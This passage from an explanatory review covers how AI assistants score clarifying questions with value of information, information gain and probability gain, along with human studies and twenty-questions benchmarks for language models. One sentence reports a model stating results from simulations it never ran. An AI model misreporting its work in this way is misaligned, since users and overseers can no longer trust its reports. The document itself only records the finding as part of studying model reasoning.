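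Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also allow for users who correct an assistant after it acts. Suppose the assistant can propose the usual restaurant, and a group with an allergy will always object. If an objection subtracts 1 from the payoff and a proposal subtracts nothing, proposing first yields 9.7 on average. Asking first subtracts 0.5 and yields 9.3. The question is still informative, but the assistant can learn the same thing from whether the user objects, with a smaller average deduction.

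### Why an ideal decision maker never loses by asking

Leaving aside the cost of asking, the value of information is never negative for someone who updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action. They could always ignore the answer and do as well on average as if they had never asked, and they change their plan only when the answer leads them to expect more from another action.

A graph makes the same point and also shows when a question is worth nothing. The horizontal axis is the probability of an allergy, and the vertical axis is expected utility. Each restaurant is a straight line, with the usual one falling from 10 to −100 and the nut-free one staying level at 8. The assistant can always choose the higher of the two, so its best expected utility falls from 10 to 8 and then stays flat. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always *convex*, meaning that it can only bend upwards.

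An answer moves the assistant from its present belief to one of several new ones. The average of the new beliefs, weighted by how likely each answer is, equals the present belief. So on a convex curve, the weighted average of the heights at the new beliefs is never below the height at the present belief. The allergy question moves the belief from 10% to either 0% or 100%, where the heights are 10 and 8. The straight line between those two points has a height of 9.8 at 10%, which is 1.8 above the curve. Ponssard uses the same property, that the maximum of linear functions is convex, for any finite number of actions and hypotheses.

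If every answer leaves the belief on the same straight stretch, the gap is zero and the question has no value, as with the user who forgets a fifth of all allergies. Entropy curves everywhere, so a question carries some information whenever its answer could change the belief.

A single answer can still lower the value the assistant expects. With a 1% chance of an allergy, the assistant would book the usual restaurant and expect 8.9. If it asks and hears "yes", it switches to the nut-free place and gets 8. That is 0.9 less than it expected before asking, but 108 more than it would have got at the usual restaurant. Van Rooy defines both measures and proves that they have the same average over the possible answers, which here is 1.08.

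### When asking does harm

The proof assumes that the assistant makes good use of the answer. Suppose again that the user forgets a fifth of all allergies, but the assistant believes every "no". It books the usual restaurant whenever it hears "no" and averages 7.64, 0.36 worse than if it had never asked. The loss is the same if the user is reliable but the assistant leaves a reported allergy out of the booking one time in five. *CLEAT* therefore scores questions by comparing runs of the same assistant with and without an answer, starting from the same point in the conversation. This is a form of outcome score, and it can be negative even when asking carries no penalty.

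The proof also assumes that asking doesn't change the available actions or their results. But the usual restaurant may fill up while the assistant waits for a reply. A designer can include a penalty for such a delay in the score, but other people's reactions are harder to quantify. If rival bidders for a used car learn that one buyer has had it inspected, they may bid differently, and that buyer can end up worse off than without the inspection.

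### Information gain as a payoff

*Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, points out that Lindley did not derive his measure from decision theory. Meanwhile, Leonard Savage had set out axioms for ranking decisions by expected utility, and *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) traces Raiffa and Schlaifer's work to those axioms. Bernardo joined the two traditions in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) by showing that expected information gain is a special case of expected utility.

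Van Rooy explains the proof with a weather forecaster, whose only action is to announce a probability for each kind of weather. The client wants to pay in a way that makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the forecaster believes there's a 70% chance of rain. If the pay were simply the probability announced for whatever happened, an honest forecast would earn 0.58 on average and a claim of certain rain 0.70, so it would pay to exaggerate. The client also wants the pay to depend only on the probability given to the weather that occurs, and not on how the forecaster divided the rest. With more than two possible outcomes, only one family of payments meets both conditions:

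$$U = A \log p(\text{what happened}) + B$$

$A$ is any positive number. $B$ may depend on the weather, but the forecaster can't affect the weather, so $B$ cancels out of any comparison between forecasts.

With this payment, the assistant does best by reporting its prior before a question and its posterior after it, so its average pay rises by the expected information gain. The constant $A$ only sets the units. Of the two measures of a single answer, the comparison with what the assistant expected beforehand becomes the fall in entropy, and the comparison with the old plan becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

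An assistant that maximises information gain therefore chooses questions as if its job were to publish a forecast about the user. In the restaurant example, the harm of an allergic reaction could enter the calculation only through $B$, where it cancels. A few people do have a payoff like this. Van Rooy mentions John Kelly's 1956 result on gambling, in which the more bits of information a tip carries, the faster the gambler's money grows.

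According to *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), Morris DeGroot generalised entropy so that any table of losses has its own measure of uncertainty. For the restaurants, that measure is the 1.8 that the assistant expects to lose by not knowing about the allergy. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) concludes that anyone who picks a measure of uncertainty has implicitly picked a set of decision problems. Measuring uncertainty in bits therefore means accepting the forecaster's utilities.

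### A payoff for guessing right

A simpler payoff gives 1 for naming the right hypothesis and 0 otherwise. The value of a question is its *probability gain*, the expected rise in the chance of a correct guess. With the eight equally likely animals, "Is it warm-blooded?" and "Is it the eagle?" both raise that chance from one in eight to one in four. They are equally good if the asker must guess straight away, although the first provides nearly twice as many bits and is more useful if further questions follow.

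Probability gain also ranks the allergy question below the cuisine question, with scores of 0.1 and 0.5, because it counts every wrong guess as equally bad.

*Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) compared these criteria with others that psychologists had used, including *impact* (the average absolute change in the probabilities) and *diagnosticity* (how many times more likely an answer is under one hypothesis than under the other). One of its examples is set on an imaginary planet where 70% of the creatures are gloms and 30% are fizos.

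| Question | Gloms answering yes | Fizos answering yes | Information gain (bits) | Probability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you wear a hula hoop? | 57% | 0% | 0.281 | 0 |
| Do you drink iced tea? | 95% | 56% | 0.158 | 0.099 |

A creature with a hula hoop is certainly a glom, and one without is equally likely to be a glom or a fizo. "Glom" is a best guess in both cases, so asking about the hula hoop can't improve the guess. A creature that doesn't drink iced tea is probably a fizo, so that answer changes the guess.

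In Nelson's simulations, the criteria often disagreed about which question to ask. With two randomly generated questions to choose from, at least two of the criteria disagreed in 7% of trials, and with fifteen they disagreed in more than 99%. Diagnosticity did worst, because it gives an infinite score to any question that might rule out a hypothesis, however rarely. Nelson recorded about 500 people walking across a university campus. No man wore a skirt, so asking about skirts had infinite diagnosticity for telling men from women, but it allowed a correct guess only 52% of the time, compared with 93% for asking about hair length.

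### Which criterion do people follow?

In an older study of medical tests, Jonathan Baron and colleagues found that people valued information that could not improve a diagnosis. They described three diseases with probabilities of 64%, 24% and 12%. One test was positive in half of the patients with the most common disease and in all those with either of the others. The most common disease remains the best guess whatever the result, yet people rated the test 48 out of 100. Baron's team called this *information bias*. Nelson replied that the bias largely disappears if information gain or impact is the standard. That defence seems weak for this task, because the doctor could run only one test before treating the patient. It would be stronger if even partly narrowing the possibilities helped with treatment.

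Nelson also asked 151 students to rank four questions about gloms and fizos, with the percentages written out. Exactly 32% of the students ranked the questions in order of information gain, 27% in order of probability gain, and none in order of diagnosticity. He gave the chance of matching a particular order by luck as one in 16. Four questions can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, so the chance is smaller and the result slightly stronger than he reported.

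A second study let people learn the probabilities by practice. In *Experience matters*, Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010) had students sort pictures of plankton into two species and told them each time whether they were right. Most needed hundreds of pictures to master the task. The 113 who mastered it then sorted 101 more, but could look at only one feature of each, such as the eye or the claw. In each of four conditions, between 82% and 97% preferred the feature with the higher probability gain. In one condition, that feature carried less than half as much information as the other (0.135 bits against 0.280).

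The same students then saw the same probabilities in writing, in a story about aliens. They and another group, who saw only written figures, leaned towards information gain. In the two conditions where the criteria conflicted, only 27% and 30% chose the feature with the higher probability gain. A student's choice in one format did not predict their choice in the other. In a follow-up where two features were tied on probability gain, students showed no clear preference for the more informative one after practice, with 12 of 22 choosing it.

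The plankton task rewarded only correct guesses, so in that task probability gain is the value of information. The students may have learned to choose what was rewarded, and might choose differently if one mistake were a hundred times worse than another. Nelson and colleagues leave open whether people can follow other criteria when they need to. The difference between the two formats also matters when people are asked to grade questions, because someone who reads a description of a task may not want the same questions as someone who has done it many times.

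### What each criterion requires

Expected information gain and probability gain need only a prior and likelihoods, though probability gain also assumes that the next step is a guess. Value of information needs three more things: the actions the assistant could take, the utility of each action under each hypothesis, and a model of which action the assistant will take. To decide whether to ask, the assistant also needs a measure of the question's burden in the same units as the utilities.

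A utility that looks hard to set may have little effect on a question's value. The −100 for an allergic reaction is a guess, but the allergy question is worth 1.8 for any figure below −10. An assistant that doesn't ask will avoid the usual restaurant anyway, so asking only helps by letting it book that restaurant when it's safe. The utility of the nut-free restaurant matters much more. If it is 9 instead of 8, the value of the question halves to 0.9. If the assistant doesn't know of a nut-free restaurant and its only alternative is to book nothing, for a utility of 0, the value rises to 9.

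## How are these scores estimated when the beliefs come from a language model?

The examples so far started with a list of hypotheses and known probabilities. A language model provides only a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) as it writes. To score questions by expected information gain, we have to use these token probabilities to estimate how likely each hypothesis is and how likely each answer would be if that hypothesis were true. The score depends on how we make these estimates.

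### Two orders, two scores

Suppose the user is thinking of either a dolphin or a shark, and the assistant might ask whether the animal breathes air. To estimate the probabilities, we can tell the model that the animal is a dolphin, read off the probability that it answers "yes", and repeat this for the shark. Alternatively, we can tell the model that the answer was "yes" and see how often it names the dolphin. For an ideal reasoner, Bayes' rule relates the two sets of probabilities, but a language model's may violate the rule because they come from different prompts.

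Say the model answers "yes" 98% of the time for the dolphin and 2% of the time for the shark. But when the prompt contains the answer, the model names the right animal only 80% of the time. If both animals are equally likely to begin with, the question's expected information gain is 0.86 bits when computed from the model's answers given the animal, and 0.28 bits when computed from its guesses of the animal given the answer. The estimates differ because the two formulas for expected information gain are equal only for a consistent set of probabilities, which this model doesn't have.

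Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured this kind of inconsistency in seven recent models. In one item, careful and careless newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. The overall probability of closure should equal the average of the probabilities given each kind of newspaper, weighted by how likely each kind is. Potash asked for each number in a separate chat. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within two percentage points of their own weighted averages. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions, so asking again and averaging would not remove them. In all seven models, the more inconsistent answers tended to be further from the truth.

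Models give more consistent probabilities when they can see their earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for violations of the rules of probability, such as giving 60% to one outcome and 50% to its opposite. In separate chats, most models broke each tested rule in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of scenarios, and Gemma 4 31B did so in one of 30. Estimating information gain usually takes many separate calls, where models are less consistent.

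### From a list of guesses to a score

BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, puts the hypothesis first. In twenty questions, each turn has five steps.

1. The model writes a varied list of candidates that fit the answers so far.

2. For each candidate, the model gives the probability of every answer the user has already given. If any of these is below 0.2, the program drops the candidate. It aims for at least 15 survivors, keeps those from earlier turns that still fit, and treats them all as equally likely.

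3. The model sees this list and proposes 15 questions that would split it roughly evenly.

4. For each question and each candidate, the program reads the model's probability for every possible answer, and computes the expected information gain.

5. The program asks the question with the highest gain and records the reply. If only one candidate is left, it guesses.

The first two steps correct faults in the models' raw guesses. When Choudhury and colleagues sampled 200 famous people one at a time, most of the guesses were of a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh, although many other people fitted the clues. Generating the guesses in one list gives more variety. The models also produce guesses that contradict earlier answers. After the answers had established that a person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini's list of 15 still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, both of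 whom the filter removed.

For a worked example, suppose the user has said that the animal lives in the sea. The model lists a shark, an octopus, a dolphin, a sea turtle, a penguin and a seagull. Its probability for that "yes" is 0.98 for each of the first four, 0.55 for the penguin and 0.10 for the seagull, so the seagull goes and the other five get 20% each. The program then compares two questions, using these invented probabilities of a "yes":

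| | Does it breathe air? | Is it cute? |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Penguin | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Sea turtle | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Octopus | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Shark | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.594 | 0.540 |
| Entropy of the answer (bits) | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Average entropy, given the animal (bits) | 0.146 | 0.853 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0.828 | 0.142 |

As in the earlier examples, the gain is the first entropy minus the second. The program asks about breathing rather than cuteness, because people who agree on the animal may still disagree about whether it is cute.

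Treating the survivors as equally likely is a shortcut. Bayes' rule would give the penguin 12% instead of 20%, because a penguin was less likely to get a "yes" to the question about the sea. The cut-off is also abrupt, since a candidate at 0.21 counts in full while one at 0.19 is dropped. Choudhury and colleagues accept this because they trust the models' probabilities for short answers much more than those for whole hypotheses.

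### Why measure uncertainty in the answers?

Choudhury and colleagues use the entropy of the answers rather than the hypotheses, because a model can give a probability for "yes" and for "no". A hypothesis may be a paragraph about somebody's taste in films, which the model could word in countless ways, so its entropy would largely reflect the wording. They recommend using the entropy of the hypotheses when the hypotheses are simple and the answers are long and free-form. It can also help to define the hypotheses differently. If a user wants a program, the asker can define the unknown as what the program should output, because many different programs do the same thing.

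Putting the hypothesis first also assumes that the asker will update on the reply by Bayes' rule, whereas putting the answer first assumes that the model will just read the reply and form a new belief. BED-LLM's actual update is somewhere in between, though the filter brings it closer to Bayes' rule.

Another awkward feature of the answer-first order is that the asker's starting belief can seem to depend on the question it is about to ask. An ideal reasoner's belief before a question equals the average of its possible beliefs afterwards, but with a language model that average can differ from question to question.

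BED-LLM's other main choice is to allow for uncertain answers. Several earlier methods assume that each hypothesis fixes the answer, and look for the question that splits the candidates most evenly. In the example, if each animal is given its more likely answer, both questions split the animals three to two and score 0.971 bits, so this approach ranks them equally. Keeping the probabilities but using only the entropy of the answer is slightly worse here, because "Is it cute?" then scores highest. Calculating the full gain takes no extra calls to the model, since both terms use the same probabilities.

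### Taking the method apart

Choudhury and colleagues tested these choices by changing one at a time. They used three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and miscellaneous things. The asker knew the category but never saw the list. These are the success rates for GPT-4o after twenty questions, in percent:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full expected information gain | 93 | 86 | 64 |
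| Entropy of the answer only | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Most even split, one fixed answer per candidate | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Answer first, then hypothesis | 70 | 55 | 26 |
| Unfiltered beliefs | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| No score: the model just asks | 45 | 45 | 34 |

Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o, so the rates are out of date. But the comparison between methods matters more, and every row uses the same model.

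The first two rows are the cleanest test of the score because the two methods differ only in how they choose among questions. With standard errors of about 3 points on each figure, the 5-point gap on animals could be chance, but the 22-point gap on celebrities is far too large for that. The gap may be larger for celebrities because questions about a person's fame or character often lack definite answers, while questions about biology usually have them. Full information gain also had the highest success rate in all 18 combinations of six models and three sets, averaging 71% against 58% for the entropy of the answer.

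The unfiltered row is harder to interpret because the final guess comes from the same belief as the questions. A model with an unfiltered belief may ask poor questions, or it may ask decent ones and then guess something the user has already ruled out. On animals and things, it did worse than the same model with no score, so applying the right formula to a bad belief can make results worse. Success was also lower when the model saw BED-LLM's lists but picked the question by its own judgement, which suggests that good candidates alone were not enough.

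BED-LLM has the model predict the answer to a question assuming the animal is, for example, a dolphin, without showing it the earlier conversation. When Choudhury and colleagues added the conversation, the success rate fell in 13 of 15 comparisons, including from 93% to 86% for GPT-4o on animals. Once the prompt names the animal, the earlier answers are mostly a distraction. They would still help the model predict the next answer if the hypothesis were broader, such as "it is a mammal".

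Newer models may need less correction. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely. Filbry and colleagues had models play twenty questions and compared their stated beliefs with those Bayes' rule would give from the models' own likelihoods. When models answered without first writing out intermediate reasoning steps, their beliefs departed from Bayes' rule after a few questions. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Reasoning models did about as well when they handled the whole update themselves as when they used a structure like BED-LLM's.

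Another experiment used invented protein classes and laboratory tests, so that the correct belief could be calculated exactly. In the simple version, reasoning models gave beliefs very close to the correct one. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the method it needed, but sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a proper simulation and did as well as an ideal reasoner.

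More reasoning is not always better, though. Potash found no sign that longer reasoning about the same question made a model more consistent.

The unfiltered row is thus probably the most dated part of the table. The penalty for putting the answer first should shrink too, because the order makes no difference to a perfectly consistent model. The case for the full score doesn't depend on weak models in the same way, because users will disagree about which animals are cute however coherent the model is.

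### Splitting programs, and looking further ahead

For some tasks, it is reasonable to assume that each hypothesis fixes the answer. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, sample complete solutions to a user's request and look for the question that best splits them. One of their examples is a request for a function that searches for an item in a list. The model writes four programs that all fit the request, and a clarifying question is a test input for which the user supplies the correct output. Two possible tests on the list 3, 5, 3 give these results, with positions counted from zero as in Python:

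| What the program returns | Search for 5 | Search for 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the item is there | True | False |
| Its position, or nothing if absent | 1 | None |
| Its position, or an error if absent | 1 | Error |
| A list of all its positions | A list containing 1 | An empty list |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 1.5 | 2 |

It is better to ask about a search for a missing item, because all four programs handle that case differently. Running the programs shows what each would return, so the entropy of the split is the full information gain, provided the user's reply is correct.

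Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this on two sets of programming problems, comparing it with test cases that the model wrote without selection. After four yes/no questions on the easier set, selection by information gain raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 70.8% to 85.6%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 79.6% to 81.5%. They conclude that stronger models gain less, but on the harder set GPT-3.5 gained 9 points and GPT-4o-mini gained 12. Some of the improvement since the start of the conversation may not come from resolving ambiguity, because worked examples can help a model solve a problem that was already clear. Both methods supplied such examples, though.

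They also treat all the sampled solutions as equally likely, and twenty questions gave them a chance to check this. They scored each game by where the right animal came in a list of ten guesses, with 10 for the top place and 0 if it was missing. These are the averages after ten questions, over 15 animals:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, all candidates equally likely | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
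| Information gain, the model's own probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| No score | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

Information gain computed from the model's own probabilities did worse than using no score in two of the three models. The probability that a model will write "elephant" depends on its tendencies in generating text, and need not match the probability that a user is thinking of an elephant.

Another method looks several questions ahead. In the one that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, describe, the model proposes some questions and sorts the candidates by whether each would get a "yes" or a "no". It then proposes follow-up questions for each group, and so on for a few turns. The program adds up the rewards along each path and asks the opening question with the highest expected total. The reward for a single question is the entropy of the split, reduced further if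 the split is uneven:

$$R = \frac{-p_{\text{yes}}\log_2 p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}\log_2 p_{\text{no}}}{1 + |p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}|/\lambda}$$

The designer sets $\lambda$. If it is 1, the score of a 60/40 split drops from 0.97 to 0.81, while an even split still scores 1. Hu and colleagues found that plain entropy didn't separate good questions from mediocre ones sharply enough. However, the adjusted rewards along a path no longer add up to the information gained.

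In tests on the game of twenty questions, medical diagnosis and troubleshooting, the method raised the success rate by 38.1% on average over prompting the model alone. Choudhury and colleagues class it as a variant of the even split, but the version of the even split they tested looks only one question ahead, so their results don't show whether planning further ahead would have helped.

All these methods need a manageable set of answers. BED-LLM uses yes/no or multiple-choice questions so that the program can read a probability for each option, but some commercial models don't reveal those probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues get around both limits by having a model rate from 0 to 10 how well the user's reply, which can be any length, fits each hypothesis. The designer then has to choose how to turn these ratings, which aren't probabilities, into weights, and that choice affects every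 later score.

### The cost of a score

Choudhury and colleagues report how long Qwen2.5-72B took to play all 100 animal games:

| Method | Time for 100 games |
|---|---|
| No score | 26 minutes |
| Full expected information gain | 2 hours 29 minutes |
| Entropy of the answer only | 2 hours 46 minutes |
| Answer first, then hypothesis | 41 hours 14 minutes |

A game takes about 16 seconds without a score and 90 seconds with the full one. Putting the answer first takes about 25 minutes a game, because the program repeatedly computes the probability of whole hypotheses. A user would probably accept a few seconds' wait before each question, but not a minute or more.

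For $N$ hypotheses and $M$ questions, Kobalczyk and colleagues count about $N + M + NM$ model calls per turn, so the total grows mainly with the product of the two. Their settings of $N = 20$ and $M = 5$ require 125 calls, compared with one for a model that just asks a question. Programming tasks need only 25, because running programs replaces the $NM$ calls. Kobalczyk and colleagues argue that the user's time is worth more than the computing, and that computing is getting cheaper. Planning several turns ahead takes more computation. With three questions at each step and three turns of planning, the method of Hu and colleagues simulates 129 questions to ask one.

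A short list of hypotheses may be enough to pick the highest-scoring question. In one game about celebrities, Choudhury and colleagues scored five questions with lists of different lengths. The questions ranked in the same order with 10 hypotheses as with 85, although their scores were still changing. Someone who uses the score as a grade or a training reward would need a longer list, because the score itself must also be accurate.

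### Whose belief should the evaluator use?

An assistant choosing its next question can only score the candidates using its own belief. Someone comparing several assistants can also score all their questions using the belief of one fixed reference model. Either method can give the wrong question a high score.

Suppose a user asks for a script without naming a programming language. Of users who make this request, 60% want Python and 40% want JavaScript, but the assistant is 98% sure of Python. Asking which language the user wants gains 0.97 bits under the true proportions, but only 0.14 bits under the assistant's belief. An overconfident assistant therefore gives a low score to a question it needs to ask.

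An assistant can also get an inflated score by forgetting the user's reply. If it goes back to even odds, asking the same question again earns a full bit. More generally, an assistant with eight equally likely candidates can gain 3 bits, while one that has narrowed them down to two can gain only 1. If assistants were compared using their own beliefs, the less informed ones would therefore seem better at asking questions.

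A reference model removes that advantage but brings other problems. If the assistant can see the user's calendar and the reference model can't, asking which day of the week suits the user can score up to 2.8 bits under the reference model's beliefs, even though the assistant already knows the answer. The evaluator can fix this by showing the reference model everything the assistant has seen. But even with the same context, the assistant may misread a word that the reference model reads correctly, and the question that would clear up the mistake then scores zero. *CLAIM*, which pools the answers of several models, has a similar weakness. A question can score well by settling a disagreement between those models, even if the assistant itself would never have been unsure about it.

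This reflects a disagreement about what makes a request ambiguous. Kobalczyk and colleagues define ambiguity by the solutions that meet the stated requirements, regardless of which model reads them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues (2025) object that ambiguity depends on the reader, which here is the model. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) also defines ambiguity relative to the model, and estimates which answers a given model could realistically produce under different readings of a request. The second view suits an assistant that has to decide what to ask, since only what is ambiguous to the assistant can spoil its work. The first seems better for judging whether users wrote clear requests.

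Choudhury and colleagues describe an ideal score that takes the chance of each answer from real users and the remaining uncertainty from the assistant's updated belief. This would correct a wrong guess about how people reply, but it would still give the highest score to an assistant that became certain of something false.

When the evaluator knows the right answer, as in a guessing game or a test with a hidden user profile, a simpler measure is the probability that the assistant gives to that answer. Asking about the programming language raises it from 2% to 100% for a JavaScript user, a gain of 5.6 bits on the logarithmic scale, and from 98% to 100% for a Python user, a gain of 0.03 bits. The average gain is 2.3 bits, about sixteen times the 0.14 bits that the assistant estimated. To compare assistants, an evaluator should use the final probability rather than the increase, because assistants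 that start out more ignorant again have more to gain. Filbry and colleagues do this by tracking the probability of the true hypothesis after each question, alongside that of an ideal reasoner that chooses its own questions.

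## Do information scores predict success in twenty questions and similar games?

In a guessing game the evaluator knows the right answer and can easily check whether players who ask higher-scoring questions win more often. Games are also easy to repeat, since a second model can give the answers. In an early attempt in 2023, Bertolazzi and colleagues used expected information gain to score the questions GPT-3.5 asked in twenty questions. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, point out that this work covered a single model. Later studies compare several models.

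BED-LLM showed that a model wins more games when a program chooses its questions by information gain. It is harder to establish that an evaluator could tell how good a player is from the information gain of the questions the player asked unaided.

### Guessing 858 objects with free-form questions

In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) had models try to identify 858 everyday objects, such as an abacus. The guesser gets no list of candidates and may ask anything except "What is the object?" or an equally trivial question. A second model answers, and a third checks that each question follows the rules. The guesser fails if it hasn't identified the object after 50 turns.

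Computing entropy requires a list of candidates, so Hutson and colleagues built two substitutes for when there is none. One tracks beliefs about properties instead of objects. After each answer, an interpreter model lists up to five properties that the answer supports or contradicts, each with a strength $r$ between −1 and 1. A contradicted property becomes its opposite, so "plastic, −0.8" becomes "not plastic, 0.8". The program multiplies the weight of each listed property by $e^r$, rescales all the weights to add up to one, and takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old one as the gain.

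The other substitute uses ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts such as "knives are sharp". It starts with every object in the database, finds the concepts whose wording resembles the answer, and keeps any object linked to at least one of them. If the list shrinks from 1,000 objects to 250, the information gain is 2 bits. The method has no rule for removing objects that have a property the answer denies, so it makes poor use of a "no".

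Llama 3.3 70B found 39.4% of the objects and needed 23.3 questions on average when it succeeded. Games with an average information gain one standard deviation higher were 43% shorter when gain was measured with properties and 19% shorter when it was measured with ConceptNet. The rank correlation between average gain and game length was −0.63 for properties and about −0.2 for ConceptNet.

### A correlation that arithmetic guarantees

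These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a player must identify one of eight equally likely animals and every answer is truthful. Whatever the player asks, the game starts with 3 bits of uncertainty and ends with none. A player who finishes in three questions averages 1 bit per question, and one who needs six averages half a bit. Average gain is 3 divided by the number of questions, so it would predict game length perfectly even if the players asked their questions at random.

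Pedrozo and colleagues' results show this clearly. Their models had to identify a target city from the world's 40 most populous by asking yes/no questions over at most 30 turns. After each answer, a separate model crossed off the cities that no longer fitted, and a question's information gain was the resulting drop in the list's entropy. In some games the guesser saw the current list at every turn, and in others it saw only the conversation. Each row averages 120 games.

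| Guesser | Reasoning | List of cities | Games won | Turns | Gain per turn (bits) | Total gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | On | Shown | 100% | 7.1 | 0.78 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | Shown | 100% | 8.9 | 0.65 | 5.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | Shown | 100% | 9.3 | 0.64 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | Shown | 77% | 16.0 | 0.42 | 4.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | Hidden | 94% | 15.8 | 0.41 | 5.32 |
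| Llama 3.1 8B | None | Hidden | 81% | 18.7 | 0.35 | 5.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | Hidden | 8% | 29.6 | 0.17 | 4.95 |

Forty equally likely cities have an entropy of 5.32 bits, so a model that won every game gained 5.32 bits in each. For these models, the gain per turn depends only on the number of turns, so it can't be separate evidence that the faster ones asked better questions.

The same argument applies only loosely to *GuessingGame*. The ConceptNet gains in a game add up to the overall shrinkage of the list, but the list can end at any size, so the total varies from game to game. The property measure has no fixed total either, because its belief starts empty, the properties have no natural end point, and successive divergences need not add up to the divergence between the first belief and the last.

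The property measure gives high scores to answers that introduce new properties. The formula needs an old probability for every property, and it assigns one in a trillion to any property that has just appeared. Say the belief is split evenly between "kitchen" and "small", and the next answer supports "metal" with a strength of 0.9. "Metal" then gets 71% of the belief, and the gain is about 27 bits. If the answer had supported "kitchen" with the same strength, "kitchen" would also have ended up at 71%, but the gain would have been 0.13 bits. Singling out one object among 858 takes fewer than 10 bits, so the 27 bits can't be information about the object.

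Average gain can still be lower in longer games even when the early questions were just as good. Two games might share the same first eight questions, after which one ends with a lucky guess and the other continues through twenty near-repeats of earlier questions. The longer game will have a much lower average, although both players did equally well until the lucky guess. The 43% figure appears to rest on each game's average gain, so it has the same problem. A cleaner test would use the gain from the first five questions to predict how many more the player needed.

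Both measures are also open to doubt because Hutson and colleagues chose their settings by how well the resulting scores tracked game length. For the property measure, they used a sample of 40 games and varied how aggressively the program discards unlikely properties. The correlation was −0.78 with the setting they adopted. With heavier discarding it went to −0.10 and then to +0.45, where higher gain went with *longer* games. The ConceptNet measure predicted game length reliably at only one of the seven similarity thresholds they tried. The property measure's correlation in the full set of games (−0.63) is weaker than in the tuning sample but still substantial, so the measure isn't pure noise. But someone who applied it to another task without a record of success to tune against could not be sure of even the direction of the relationship.

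Correlations were strongest for human players, at −0.95 for two of the paper's authors and −0.90 for two volunteers, with 40 games each. Hutson and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the measure captures informativeness in general. But a nearly constant total score per game would produce the same correlations, and this explanation seems at least as likely for people who usually finished within ten questions.

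Comparing question types avoids the problem of averages. Hutson and colleagues scored each type in ordinary games, then ran new games in which Llama could ask only one type of question, apart from direct guesses. Scores are in standard deviations from the mean.

| Question type | Property score | ConceptNet score | Success with this type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute, such as colour or material | +0.19 | +0.24 | 35.8% |
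| Function | −0.07 | −0.18 | 31.0% |
| Location | −0.19 | +0.08 | 18.4% |

The property score ranks the three types correctly. ConceptNet ranks location above function, which is wrong by a wide margin. With only three types to rank, one correct ranking is mild support.

### What changing the questions adds

Hutson and colleagues also changed how the models asked questions, which provides evidence that the correlations can't. Llama often got stuck in series such as "Is it made in Ohio?", "Is it made in New York?" and "Is it made in Germany?", and its average information gain dropped sharply during them. When the rules forbade two questions of the same type in a row, its success rate rose from 39.4% to 80.0%. When the rules required open questions, except for direct guesses, its success rate reached 97.4% and it needed only 8.3 questions on average. Open questions also raised GPT-4o's success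 rate from 64.1% to 98.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's from 74.1% to 87.3%.

The objects and the answering model stayed the same, so the change in questioning must have caused the improvement. This rules out the possibility that easy objects produced both the short games and the high scores. It also shows how much a model can improve without new knowledge. By default, Llama asked open questions only 5.9% of the time.

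How much the information score contributed is less clear. Anyone reading the transcripts would have noticed the loop about Ohio and Germany, and the obvious fix would have been to ban repeats. Open questions win partly because they let the answerer say more, and the answer to "What is it used for?" can nearly give the object away. So the experiment supports a broad rule about question formats that the score happened to suggest, but it doesn't test whether the higher-scoring of two open questions is the better one to ask.

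### Scoring a question against what is left to learn

For their twenty-questions games, Huang and colleagues used expected information gain over a list of candidates that the guesser never sees. After the game, a separate model works out how each of the 405 candidates would answer each question, and a program replays the game with the soft likelihoods described earlier. Because less uncertainty remains later in a game, they divide the expected gain by the entropy at that point:

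$$\mathrm{nEIG}(q) = \frac{\mathrm{EIG}(q)}{H(p)}$$

This *normalised* expected information gain is the share of the remaining uncertainty that a question should remove. It adjusts for how much uncertainty is left, but it gives equally good splits different scores at different stages of the game. With Huang and colleagues' allowance for errors, a question that splits the candidates exactly in half gains about 0.84 bits. That is 10% of the uncertainty when all 405 candidates are equally likely, 42% when four are left and 84% when two are left. The same split scores more than eight times as much at the end as at the start, so a player who narrows the list quickly gets more turns when few candidates are left and scores are higher.

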